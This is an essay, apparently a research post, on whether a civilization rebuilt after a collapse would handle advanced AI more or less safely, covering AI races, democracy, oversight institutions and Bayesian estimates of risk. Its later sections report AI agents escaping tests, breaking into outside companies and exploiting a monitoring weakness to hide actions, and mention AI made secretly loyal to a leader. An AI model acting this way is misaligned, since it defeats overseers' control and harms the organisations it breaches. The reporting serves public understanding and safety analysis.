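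Too much caution could also help cause a collapse. MacAskill describes how in his "Butlerian backlash" scenario, whose name recalls the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. After several frightening close calls, a religious or ideological movement wins a complete ban on advanced AI, while birth rates keep falling. Without AI to replace the missing workers, the shrinking population has to give up one specialized industry after another. By 2400, only a few hundred million people are left, living in low-technology states.

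MacAskill calls the idea speculative, and Simon doubted the part about population. Groups that have many children would tend to replace those that have few, so the decline might reverse before industry disappeared. A ban on advanced AI could also still allow people to make simpler chips and machines. If the decline did happen, though, the population would eventually grow again, and people would face AGI a second time, several centuries after the close calls that led to the ban.

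## Would a rebuilt world have governments and values better suited to AI?

Rebuilders could inherit good safety research, have decades to use it, and still build dangerous AI because their government ordered it. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead gives more weight to the character of the people and institutions in charge than to early preparation. He thinks it is very hard to prepare for something like advanced AI decades ahead, because nobody knows what work will be needed. Capable people in an open and peaceful society would help whatever form the technology took. He expects the risk of misaligned superintelligence to be much higher if less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

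If people keep control of AI, politics also affects how good the future is. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill points out that somebody has to decide whose instructions a superintelligence follows. By default, the board of whichever project built it would have the final say. If AI soon did nearly all the world's work, that board could become something like a world government. A dictatorship that aligned its AI perfectly might therefore end up ruling everyone.

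### From catastrophe to war to an AI race

Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the most explicit argument that a catastrophe would make the politics of AI worse. Tomasik observes that most disasters would cause disorder, not extinction. In a 2008 survey, experts' median estimates were a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a billion people and a 1% chance that it would kill everyone. Tomasik expects disorder on that scale to make further wars more likely.

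War and hostility push governments to develop decisive weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built their own bombs during the Cold War. India developed its bomb in response to its conflict with China, and Pakistan began its program after losing a war to India in 1971. Governments in this position spend heavily, take risks to be first, and find it hard to cooperate with their enemies.

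Tomasik expects governments to control AGI projects too, because he doubts that any military would leave such a powerful technology to a private company. Hostile governments would then race to build whatever AGI they could get to work, with little time to make it safe.

An example with invented numbers shows why hostility matters as well as competition. Suppose launching an AI system now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and another year of testing would cut this to 5%. There is a 30% chance that a rival launches its own untested system during that year, also with a 20% risk. A government that would not mind the rival succeeding faces a 9.5% risk if it waits (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%), so it should wait. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe faces what it sees as a 33.5% risk of disaster if it waits (30% + 0.7 × 5%), so it launches now.

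Timing is the weak point in Tomasik's argument when it is applied to a rebuilt civilization. In his nuclear examples, governments built the weapons while the war or rivalry was still going on. Rebuilders might not have advanced chips again for centuries, and hostility from wars fought in the first decades of hunger could have faded by then. France and Germany signed a treaty of friendship in 1963, only 18 years after the Second World War ended. The argument is therefore strongest for a setback of a decade or two, after which the same governments might resume the same AI race while also wanting revenge for a new war.

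### Could a disaster make countries cooperate?

The second half of Tomasik's essay considers how a catastrophe might improve matters. A shared danger can unite enemies. In a 1954 experiment at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, two groups of boys at a summer camp became hostile, and researchers then brought them together by giving them problems that neither group could solve alone. Countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. But the Second World War would not have happened without the First, and Tomasik thinks wars generally lead to more wars.

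Soeren Mindermann, a commenter on the GiveWell post, suggested that people would learn more about cooperation from a catastrophe caused by a failure to cooperate. Beckstead doubted this, replying that such failures have probably contributed to many devastating wars, and that those wars do not seem to have made countries much better at cooperating on problems such as climate change.

Scarce resources might also help. Some political scientists think that large oil reserves keep authoritarian rulers in power, partly because a government that sells oil needs less tax from its citizens, so a world with less oil might be more democratic. Others dispute this, and some studies suggest instead that authoritarian governments extract their resources faster. In a rebuilt country, a ruler who controlled the only large dam or coal seam might also have the same advantage that rulers of oil states have now.

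Simon Knutsson, a researcher who discussed the essay with Tomasik, suggested that a society able to rebuild and settle space must have learned to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly. Tomasik replied that a dictator or fierce group loyalty can also stop people from fighting each other, and that neither would make them kind to outsiders. He concluded in 2013 that catastrophes would probably hurt the prospects for cooperation more than help them, though he was far from certain.

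In July 2015 he added a note that changed part of his conclusion. He had hoped that preventing catastrophes would appeal even to people who care only about reducing suffering, since a more cooperative world would probably cause less of it. He became less hopeful because some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, have a fairly high chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of only causing disorder. Extinction would prevent the suffering he expects a spacefaring humanity to spread. He therefore stopped supporting work on existential risks other than AGI. He did not withdraw his claim that catastrophes lead to wars and wars to AI races.

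### Which countries would be left?

Beckstead and MacAskill both expect a catastrophe to weaken democracy. Over the last few centuries, people have abolished slavery, extended the vote and become more tolerant of other religions. Beckstead knows of no earlier period with comparable progress, and he is not confident that this progress would resume after a catastrophe. If a disaster hit open societies hardest, authoritarian countries would become relatively more powerful.

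MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic now than we should expect if history ran again. He also expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas.

OscarD considers them too confident. A nuclear war would devastate the United States and Europe, but also Russia, China, and much of Africa and the Middle East. The least affected places would probably be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. They are far from most of the likely targets, the ocean would keep their coasts warmer, and they can feed more people than live there. They are also unusually democratic. OscarD reached this list partly by asking language models, but also cites a study that ranks Australia and New Zealand among the island nations most resilient to a loss of sunlight.

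Some of these democracies are young. The army ruled Argentina until 1983 and Chile until 1990, and most South Africans could not vote in a national election before 1994. Famine and large numbers of refugees would strain these countries far more than anything they have experienced since then. Australia and New Zealand have been democracies for more than a century, so they are better evidence for OscarD's view. But the argument applies only to nuclear winter. A pandemic might spare whichever countries closed their borders first, and a dictatorship could do that as quickly as a democracy.

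Colin Rust, another commenter on the GiveWell post, pointed out that historians usually credit the Black Death with social progress in western Europe. So many workers died that the survivors could demand higher wages or leave their lords' land, and serfdom faded. In much of eastern Europe, though, landlords bound peasants more tightly to the land over the following centuries. Scarce labour helps workers only if rulers cannot force them to stay. Any gain might end once a rebuilt society had advanced AI. MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic when AI frees their rulers from needing people to work or fight.

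### Would the first to industrialize be democratic?

Dozens of small democracies would have little influence over AI if a dictatorship industrialized first and conquered them. OscarD therefore asks what kind of society would come to dominate, and relies on *Why Nations Fail*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that "inclusive" institutions, which let many people take part in government, lead to lasting growth, unlike "extractive" institutions, which let a small group exploit everyone else. If the theory is right, the society that eventually dominates a rebuilt world will probably be fairly democratic.

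However, the theory has an exception that fits rebuilders unusually well. According to a review that Tomasik quotes, extractive institutions can also produce growth while an economy is far behind the most advanced technology. Stalin's Soviet Union industrialized quickly with machines and methods that foreigners had already developed. Rebuilders with old textbooks would be catching up with a vanished civilization for decades, perhaps until they had AI as good as that of 2026. A dictatorship might manage this well enough, and the advantages of an open society would matter most afterward. Tomasik considers technology more inevitable than democracy, because countries that fear conquest have to improve their weapons but don't have to hold elections.

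OscarD also tried to estimate how often democracy arises on its own. Using Anthropic's model Claude, OscarD compiled a list of 74 major civilizations, scored how democratic each was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it, then checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, in present-day Mexico. If more than a few dozen separate societies existed after a collapse, OscarD would expect at least one to develop some democratic elements.

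The arithmetic roughly supports this. If each society had a 4-in-74 chance of developing democracy, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 36 would do so. But at that rate, any particular society, including the first to industrialize, would have only about a 5% chance of inventing democracy on its own. OscarD calls the count "weak evidence" because it is hard to judge how democratic an ancient society was, and because democracy might have appeared with industry anyway.

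But rebuilders would not have to invent democracy if they remembered it. OscarD expects that people in places like Australia would remember it and want it back if recovery took decades or centuries, though perhaps not if it took millennia. Written records could preserve the idea for longer. The founders of the United States studied the governments of Athens and Rome some 2,000 years later, although they often treated Athens as a warning.

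OscarD concludes that a rebuilt civilization would quite likely be democratic, but probably less so than today's world. This is closer to MacAskill's position than the disagreement over surviving regions suggests.

### A hundred rebuilt worlds

When Aldred asked how values would turn out in 100 worlds that collapsed and regained their technology, four people gave numbers, including Aldred.

| Forecaster | Worse values | Similar | Better |
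|---|---|---|---|
| Will Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Jack_S | 45 | no estimate | 55 |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 |

These numbers are guesses by forum users, and Guthmann wrote that he had almost no idea, so the reasons behind them are more useful. Jack_S had discussed the question in a reading group, which came up with an argument for each side. The optimistic argument is based on the assumption that our values are about average for a civilization after 3,000 years of development. Survivors would start with much better values than people had in 1000 BC, so they would probably end up with better values than ours.

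The pessimistic argument is that we have been unusually lucky to avoid outcomes such as centuries of global rule by fascists or communists. A deep enough collapse would destroy literacy and education, so survivors would lose their head start and need to be lucky again.

David Manheim questioned the assumption that moral progress was a matter of luck. Moral reasoning had developed over time, and he saw no reason to think it would not do so again. Jack_S answered that much of this development depended on accidents, such as which empires dominated the world while it modernized. Manheim agreed that history could have gone differently but did not accept that it would have gone worse. He suggested that a different empire might have brought a more equal economy sooner.

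How many people and books survive may matter more than who is right about the role of luck. Manheim thought most modern values would last if fewer than 99% of people died, although some useful norms might never return. In Aldred's scenario, where 10% of the population survives, many survivors would have been taught that slavery is wrong. A collapse that left a few thousand illiterate foragers would be much closer to starting history again.

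The disaster could also favour some people's values over others'. OscarD thinks ruthless people might do best at first, by looting, but within a few years the communities that cooperated well would have better chances. However, cooperation within a village does not guarantee trust between countries, which an AI race would test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also replied to Aldred, thought differences in how well people coordinated after a collapse would matter more than differences in their values.

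### If AI arrives before good values do

Aldred asked people to count a world as "similar" if its values got worse after a collapse but eventually returned to their old path. This could be badly misleading for AI. Replying to OscarD, Denkenberger warned that temporarily worse values could shape the values of AGI, which might then make them permanent. He also thought a rebuilt world could be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism, which could become permanent too.

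Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a permanent regime of this kind as an existential catastrophe. Past dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or the people rebelled. A government with obedient AI soldiers and police would have much less to fear from its army or its people, and an AI system could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died.

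Whether democracy or advanced AI returns first therefore matters a great deal. If democracy took 300 years to return and advanced AI took 200, democracy might never return at all. Inherited AI methods would make this more likely, because they would speed up technological recovery but not political recovery. A slow return of chips would make it less likely.

### One leading country or several rivals

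The first country to industrialize again might not be the only one for long. Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but Belgium, France, the United States and the German states all industrialized within a few decades of it. After a collapse, other countries might be poorer and farther away, but they could find the same surviving textbooks. A lead in advanced chips might last longer, since these depend on many specialized suppliers.

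MacAskill sees a long lead as one way a country today could slow AI down without a treaty. The country could, for example, require that people stay involved in AI research, or choose not to pool its companies' chips. Pooling them would roughly triple the compute available for the largest training runs. But nothing would force the country to slow down, and it could use its lead to dominate everyone else.

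Today, other countries can limit what a country that leads in AI does. The United States relies on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan for essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Forethought notes that this would give them considerable bargaining power. In a rebuilt world, a country that industrialized early would have had to build the whole chain at home, so no foreign government could threaten to withhold part of it.

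Its own citizens might not be safe either. MacAskill cites a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power by making AI systems loyal to one leader, hiding that loyalty, or keeping the most capable systems to themselves. He suggests buying military AI from several companies and having several branches of government oversee it. A country with one chip factory and one AI laboratory could not easily buy from several companies.

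MacAskill nevertheless leans modestly towards fewer powers. One trusted coalition would lower the risk of global war, and it could more easily coordinate defences against pandemics and give up dangerous technologies.

He also makes a mathematical argument. Suppose the value of the future depends on five challenges, such as how people share power and how they treat digital minds. Each gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the total value is the product of the scores, so a score near 0 on any challenge brings the total near 0. If the scores are independent, the average total is 1/32 (0.5 to the fifth power). If a single decision-maker gets the same score on all five, the average total is 1/6, more than five times as high, though the average score on each challenge is still 0.5.

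The benefit disappears if each of the single decision-maker's scores is about 28% lower, because the average total then falls back to 1/32. MacAskill calls the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralized power has a terrible record.

Trying to become the only power could still provoke a war, as in OscarD's scenario of a losing country that attacks out of fear. OscarD adds that sabotaging a rival's AGI project might gain time for safety work but make escalation more likely. Forethought warns that several ways of stopping one country or regime from dominating could worsen an arms race.

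A world with only one power might be unstable in other ways. Simon, who commented on MacAskill's draft, argued that rulers treat their people better when they fear outside enemies, so a world government might exploit its citizens until they rebelled. He also thought that competing AI systems might value humans as partners and so have more reason to keep them around.

An agreement between rivals would avoid both the war and the single ruler. MacAskill thinks a leading country should prefer 80% of an enormous gain to an 80% chance of all of it, so it has good reason to promise its rivals a share. Countries could also limit the number of chips or power stations they build each year. Each could see whether the others kept to the limit, and stop cooperating if they didn't. Like a ban on AI, the limit would be easiest to check while there were few chip factories.

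The difficulty would be trust, which MacAskill expects a catastrophe to reduce, though he also points out that hostile countries can make peace, as Egypt and Israel did in the late 1970s after several wars. One of the kinds of leader he prefers is a coalition of democracies that balance one another's power. A rebuilt world could have such a coalition only if at least two democracies reached advanced AI at about the same time. This is another reason it matters whether Australia, New Zealand and the southern half of South America would all stay democratic.

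### Rebuilding AI oversight

A collapse severe enough to end chipmaking would almost certainly close all the organizations that now check what AI developers do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies under the European Union's AI law. Non-profit groups such as METR, in the United States, run their own tests, and the largest AI companies have internal safety teams and written rules for when to hold back a model.

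Rebuilders could copy laws from a book, but a testing body also needs access to unreleased models, staff who notice misleading test results, and a way to stop a release. Less formal checks would be missing too. Forethought lists journalists who expose misconduct, investors and customers who can choose between companies, and researchers who can refuse to work for a reckless one. These people could do little if the state ran the only laboratory and the only newspaper.

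One reader of MacAskill's draft thought a second attempt might not be so bad, partly because rebuilders could study which institutions had failed and would be free of the incentives that keep the existing ones in place.

MacAskill notes that researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than electing whichever candidate gets the most votes, but he knows of no major institution that has made much use of their findings. Any change in the rules would take power from someone who has it. After a collapse, many of the people who had held power would have no position left to defend. A new government could likewise require outside tests of every powerful AI system before any AI company existed to lobby against the rule.

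Germany tried to start again after its defeat in each world war. The first attempt, the Weimar Republic, lasted only 14 years. The politicians who wrote West Germany's constitution in 1949 had studied how it failed. They allowed parliament to remove a chancellor only if it elected a successor at the same time, a rule that still applies. They also had help from the United States, Britain and France, which occupied the country and insisted on a democratic constitution. After a global collapse, there might be no stable democracies to help.

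The old incentives would also return with the industry. A fresh start would let people write the rules before then, but once AI could make money or win wars, companies would have a reason to weaken those rules and generals would have a reason to ignore them.

Rebuilders would also be writing rules for a technology they had only read about. MacAskill recommends temporary agreements when nobody yet knows the right decision. His example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started after five years. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were not final.

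An expiry date would be a serious drawback for AI oversight, because the rules would come up for renewal just as AI was becoming valuable. MacAskill acknowledges that people might spend enormous sums to gain influence before the vote. Rebuilders might do better to let the technical limits expire but make the inspectors' powers and funding permanent.

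## How far does the first attempt predict the second?

A rebuilt civilization would be attempting something ours has already started, so our results should be some evidence about its chances. The technical difficulty of aligning advanced AI would be much the same for any society, but societies could differ greatly in how well they handle the technology, and ours may not be typical.

### Chance and ignorance

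Simon, who commented on MacAskill's draft, compared two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Before the first toss, each has a 50% chance of landing heads. After landing heads once, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the other coin must have two heads, so it will land heads every time.

Simon thought alignment might be like the second coin. Nobody knows yet whether developers can align any AI system by training it on enough data. If one society succeeded this way, the method would work again in a rerun. The rerun would then add no risk from misaligned AI, however dangerous the first run had seemed beforehand.

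Someone who replied to Simon pointed out that many real cases are somewhere in between. People are unsure how large the risk is, and whatever its size, the outcome depends partly on luck. For example, luck could affect which company finishes first or whether engineers notice a fault in time to fix it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one success should change the estimate. Suppose someone has an 80% credence (degree of belief) that the risk in each run is 1%, and a 20% credence that it is 46%. The average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46%, or 10%. The first run then succeeds, which had a 99% chance of happening if the risk was low and a 54% chance if it was high. By Bayes' rule:

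credence in the low risk = (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54) = 0.792 / 0.9 = 88%

That leaves a 12% chance that the high risk is the true one, so the estimate for the rerun is 0.88 × 1% + 0.12 × 46%, or about 6.4%. If the rerun also succeeded, the estimate for a third attempt would be about 4.1%. With a 10% chance of a setback after the first success, Sisyphus risk falls from 0.9 to about 0.58 percentage points.

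More generally, if m is the average risk and v is the variance of the possible risks (a measure of how widely they are spread), then:

estimate after one success = m − v / (1 − m)

If the risk is pure chance, v is zero and the estimate stays at 10%. If the 10% reflects only ignorance, with 90% credence in complete safety and 10% credence in certain disaster, v is 0.09 and the estimate falls to zero. In the example above, v is about 0.032.

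MacAskill thought the first attempt was a weaker guide to the second for engineered pandemics than for AI. A society can go decades without anyone releasing a dangerous virus and be no safer the following year. Pandemics therefore matter somewhat more relative to AI if civilization might have to go through the time of perils twice.

### If nobody has succeeded yet

This reassurance depends on a success, and there has not been one. If a war or a natural pandemic caused civilization to collapse in December 2026, the survivors' descendants would know no more than we do about how hard alignment is. Their estimate would still be 10%, because neither event is evidence about alignment.

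A collapse caused by AI would be evidence that the risk is high. Suppose a failed takeover that leaves survivors has a 5% chance of happening if the risk is high, but only a 0.5% chance if it is low. Survivors of one should raise their credence that the risk is high from 20% to about 71%, and their estimate of the risk in the second attempt to about 33%. They might be more careful, but they would also have good reason to think the problem was harder than people had hoped.

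Even a real success the first time would be less reassuring if the rebuilt civilization did less alignment research. Suppose alignment takes a fixed amount of research, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years. A civilization that does 18 years of research before building advanced AI has a 10% risk of failing. If it succeeds, alignment must take 18 years or less. A rebuilt civilization that also did 18 years would then be certain to succeed, while one that did only 9 would have a 50% risk of failing.

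One success doesn't guarantee another in this example, even though the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than luck. Rebuilders could safely do less research if they inherited the old methods or rediscovered them while learning to build capable AI. Otherwise, how much the first success should reassure them depends on whether they are as careful as the people who achieved it.

### Which futures can people change?

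MacAskill agreed with Simon that the risk from misaligned AI should be lower in a rerun, but replied that the same reasoning also reduces the value of safety research today. If AI takeover is almost certain, or almost impossible, and nobody can change that, work on alignment makes no difference. He thought people deciding what to do should focus on futures in which their actions could affect the outcome.

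This reply is only partly convincing, because more research can still reduce a high risk. In the example with risks of 1% and 46%, suppose safety work could halve either one. Halving the first-run risk lowers it by 5 percentage points, whether the 10% comes from chance or from ignorance. Preventing every later setback lowers the overall risk by 0.9 points if the risk is pure chance, but by only 0.58 if one success is evidence that the risk is low. Simon's distinction therefore makes preventing setbacks about a third less valuable relative to safety research.

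Another commenter objected that MacAskill treats a future with little danger from AI as uninteresting. If AI takeover is unlikely, other global catastrophes are the main threat to a good future, so preventing them becomes more important. That is a good reason to prevent a collapse, though it has little to do with the danger of developing AI again.

### Regression to the mean

MacAskill thinks our society is handling AI unusually well, though only by a low standard, and he expects a rebuilt society to be closer to average.

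Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually good result often owes something to luck, and luck tends not to repeat itself. The students with the best marks in one exam usually get somewhat lower marks in the next, even if they are still above the class average. The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a rerun after a collapse that comes before advanced AI:

expected rerun risk = average risk + c × (first-run risk − average risk)

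Here c measures how closely the second society resembles the first in its handling of AI. It is 1 if they are equally good at it, and 0 if knowing about the first gives no information about the second. With a first-run risk of 10%, the formula gives:

| Average risk for all such societies | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 11% |

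After a ten-year setback, c might be close to 1, since many of the same people, laws and companies would still be there. After several thousand years, it would be close to 0. MacAskill's example, with a risk of 5% on the first attempt and 20% on the second, is consistent with a c of 0 and an average risk of 20%. If c were 0.5, the rerun risk would be 12.5%, and Sisyphus risk would be about 1.2 percentage points, down from 1.9.

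A teacher can work out the class average from many students, but only one civilization has ever tried to build advanced AI, and it has not finished. So nobody knows the average risk, how much societies differ, or what c is. Without other evidence, the natural assumption is that our society is about average, in which case the rerun should be about as dangerous as the first run. Regression to the mean is a reason to expect the rerun to go worse only if we already have grounds to think we are doing better than most societies would.

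MacAskill has admitted doubts about a closely related view, that a rebuilt civilization would have worse values than ours because ours is unusually democratic and liberal. After others challenged him, he wrote that the case for it did not feel very strong and that there were obvious reasons someone might be biased towards it. People who work in AI safety might be similarly biased about how well their own society is handling AI.

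The collapse would be evidence about the society that suffered it, but it is hard to know whether that evidence would be favorable. A society that blundered into nuclear war may have been worse than average at avoiding disasters, so its successors might do better. But MacAskill suggests that a society that suffered a setback after superintelligence was more likely to be liberal than authoritarian, which is a reason to think the opposite. One of his readers explained that a world government could prevent many global catastrophes, so such catastrophes are more likely where power is divided.

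If the collapse came after a successful first attempt, rebuilders would have to weigh that success against any decline in competence. In the earlier example, the success lowers the estimate from 10% to 6.4%, so a rebuilt society would have to be about 1.6 times as dangerous with the same technology to bring it back to 10%. After a collapse in 2026, rebuilders would have no success to offset even a small decline.

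### What AI companies did in 2026

We can at least test MacAskill's premise against what people have done so far. Agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside computers several times in 2026. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI later said that agents in its earlier training experiments had found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another, although it had not enabled either in many of those environments.

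Anthropic, Meta and Google had the same problem as OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations. Meta's Muse model got into another company's systems after a testing firm mistakenly left it with internet access. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

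Four leading developers could not reliably keep their systems inside a test, which is a poor record by ordinary engineering standards. Their record is also evidence that people can find dangerous faults before AI is powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and that companies will sometimes admit to them.

Besides admitting the fault, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and added automatic monitoring that uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models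 could use tools.

Those changes did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used teams of agents to attack its defences and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

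Outside evaluators were less reassured. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the two organizations had not verified this.

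Anthropic's record is just as mixed. It had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises, because Anthropic gave up its pledge just as competition was giving it more to lose by pausing.

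Nine months later, Anthropic did delay a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors had an obvious interest in speed.

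The company used the time for safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and that over 100 more employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up for part of the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

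No law required these pauses, which cost the companies money, and some came before anyone had been seriously hurt. But OpenAI's two training pauses add up to less than a month, while Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but the company decides what is unacceptable. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable".

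Careful companies could also fail if alignment is hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the true risk is closer to 46% than 1%, a society could handle AI much better than most and still be in great danger.

### What governments did

In January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. That September, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has since passed a law on AI audits.

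The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI, with powers that few governments have ever had over a technology this new. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission had not used the strongest of these powers by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, though officially it had only asked them for information. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and the break-ins happened while companies were training or testing models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that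 lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Regulators also have trouble finding out what happened. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

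The United States has relied more on voluntary promises. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to know whether the audits will find anything, or how a company will respond if they do.

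### Is this better than average?

The way people have handled other dangerous technologies is the closest thing to a larger sample. The United States developed the atomic bomb in secret and used it on a city three weeks after the first test. Biologists were much more careful in 1974, when leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely held off until the following year, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules.

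Companies seem to be handling AI in 2026 better than the Manhattan Project handled its work, because they have published far more about their failures, but worse than the biologists did, because they have not all stopped together. These comparisons are weak evidence about a rebuilt civilization, since all three cases come from one civilization within a single century. The cases also involve very different amounts of money, as the biologists did not have to restrain trillion-dollar companies.

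I think MacAskill's premise is plausible by the low standard he sets, mainly because outsiders helped uncover the failures. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI announced its part in it. A newspaper's questions led to Google's disclosure, and independent evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. A dictatorship with a single state laboratory would have none of these checks.

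But our advantage over a rebuilt society may be small. The outsiders mostly found problems after they had happened, and the companies still decided how long to stop. A rebuilt democracy with several developers and an independent press might do just as well.
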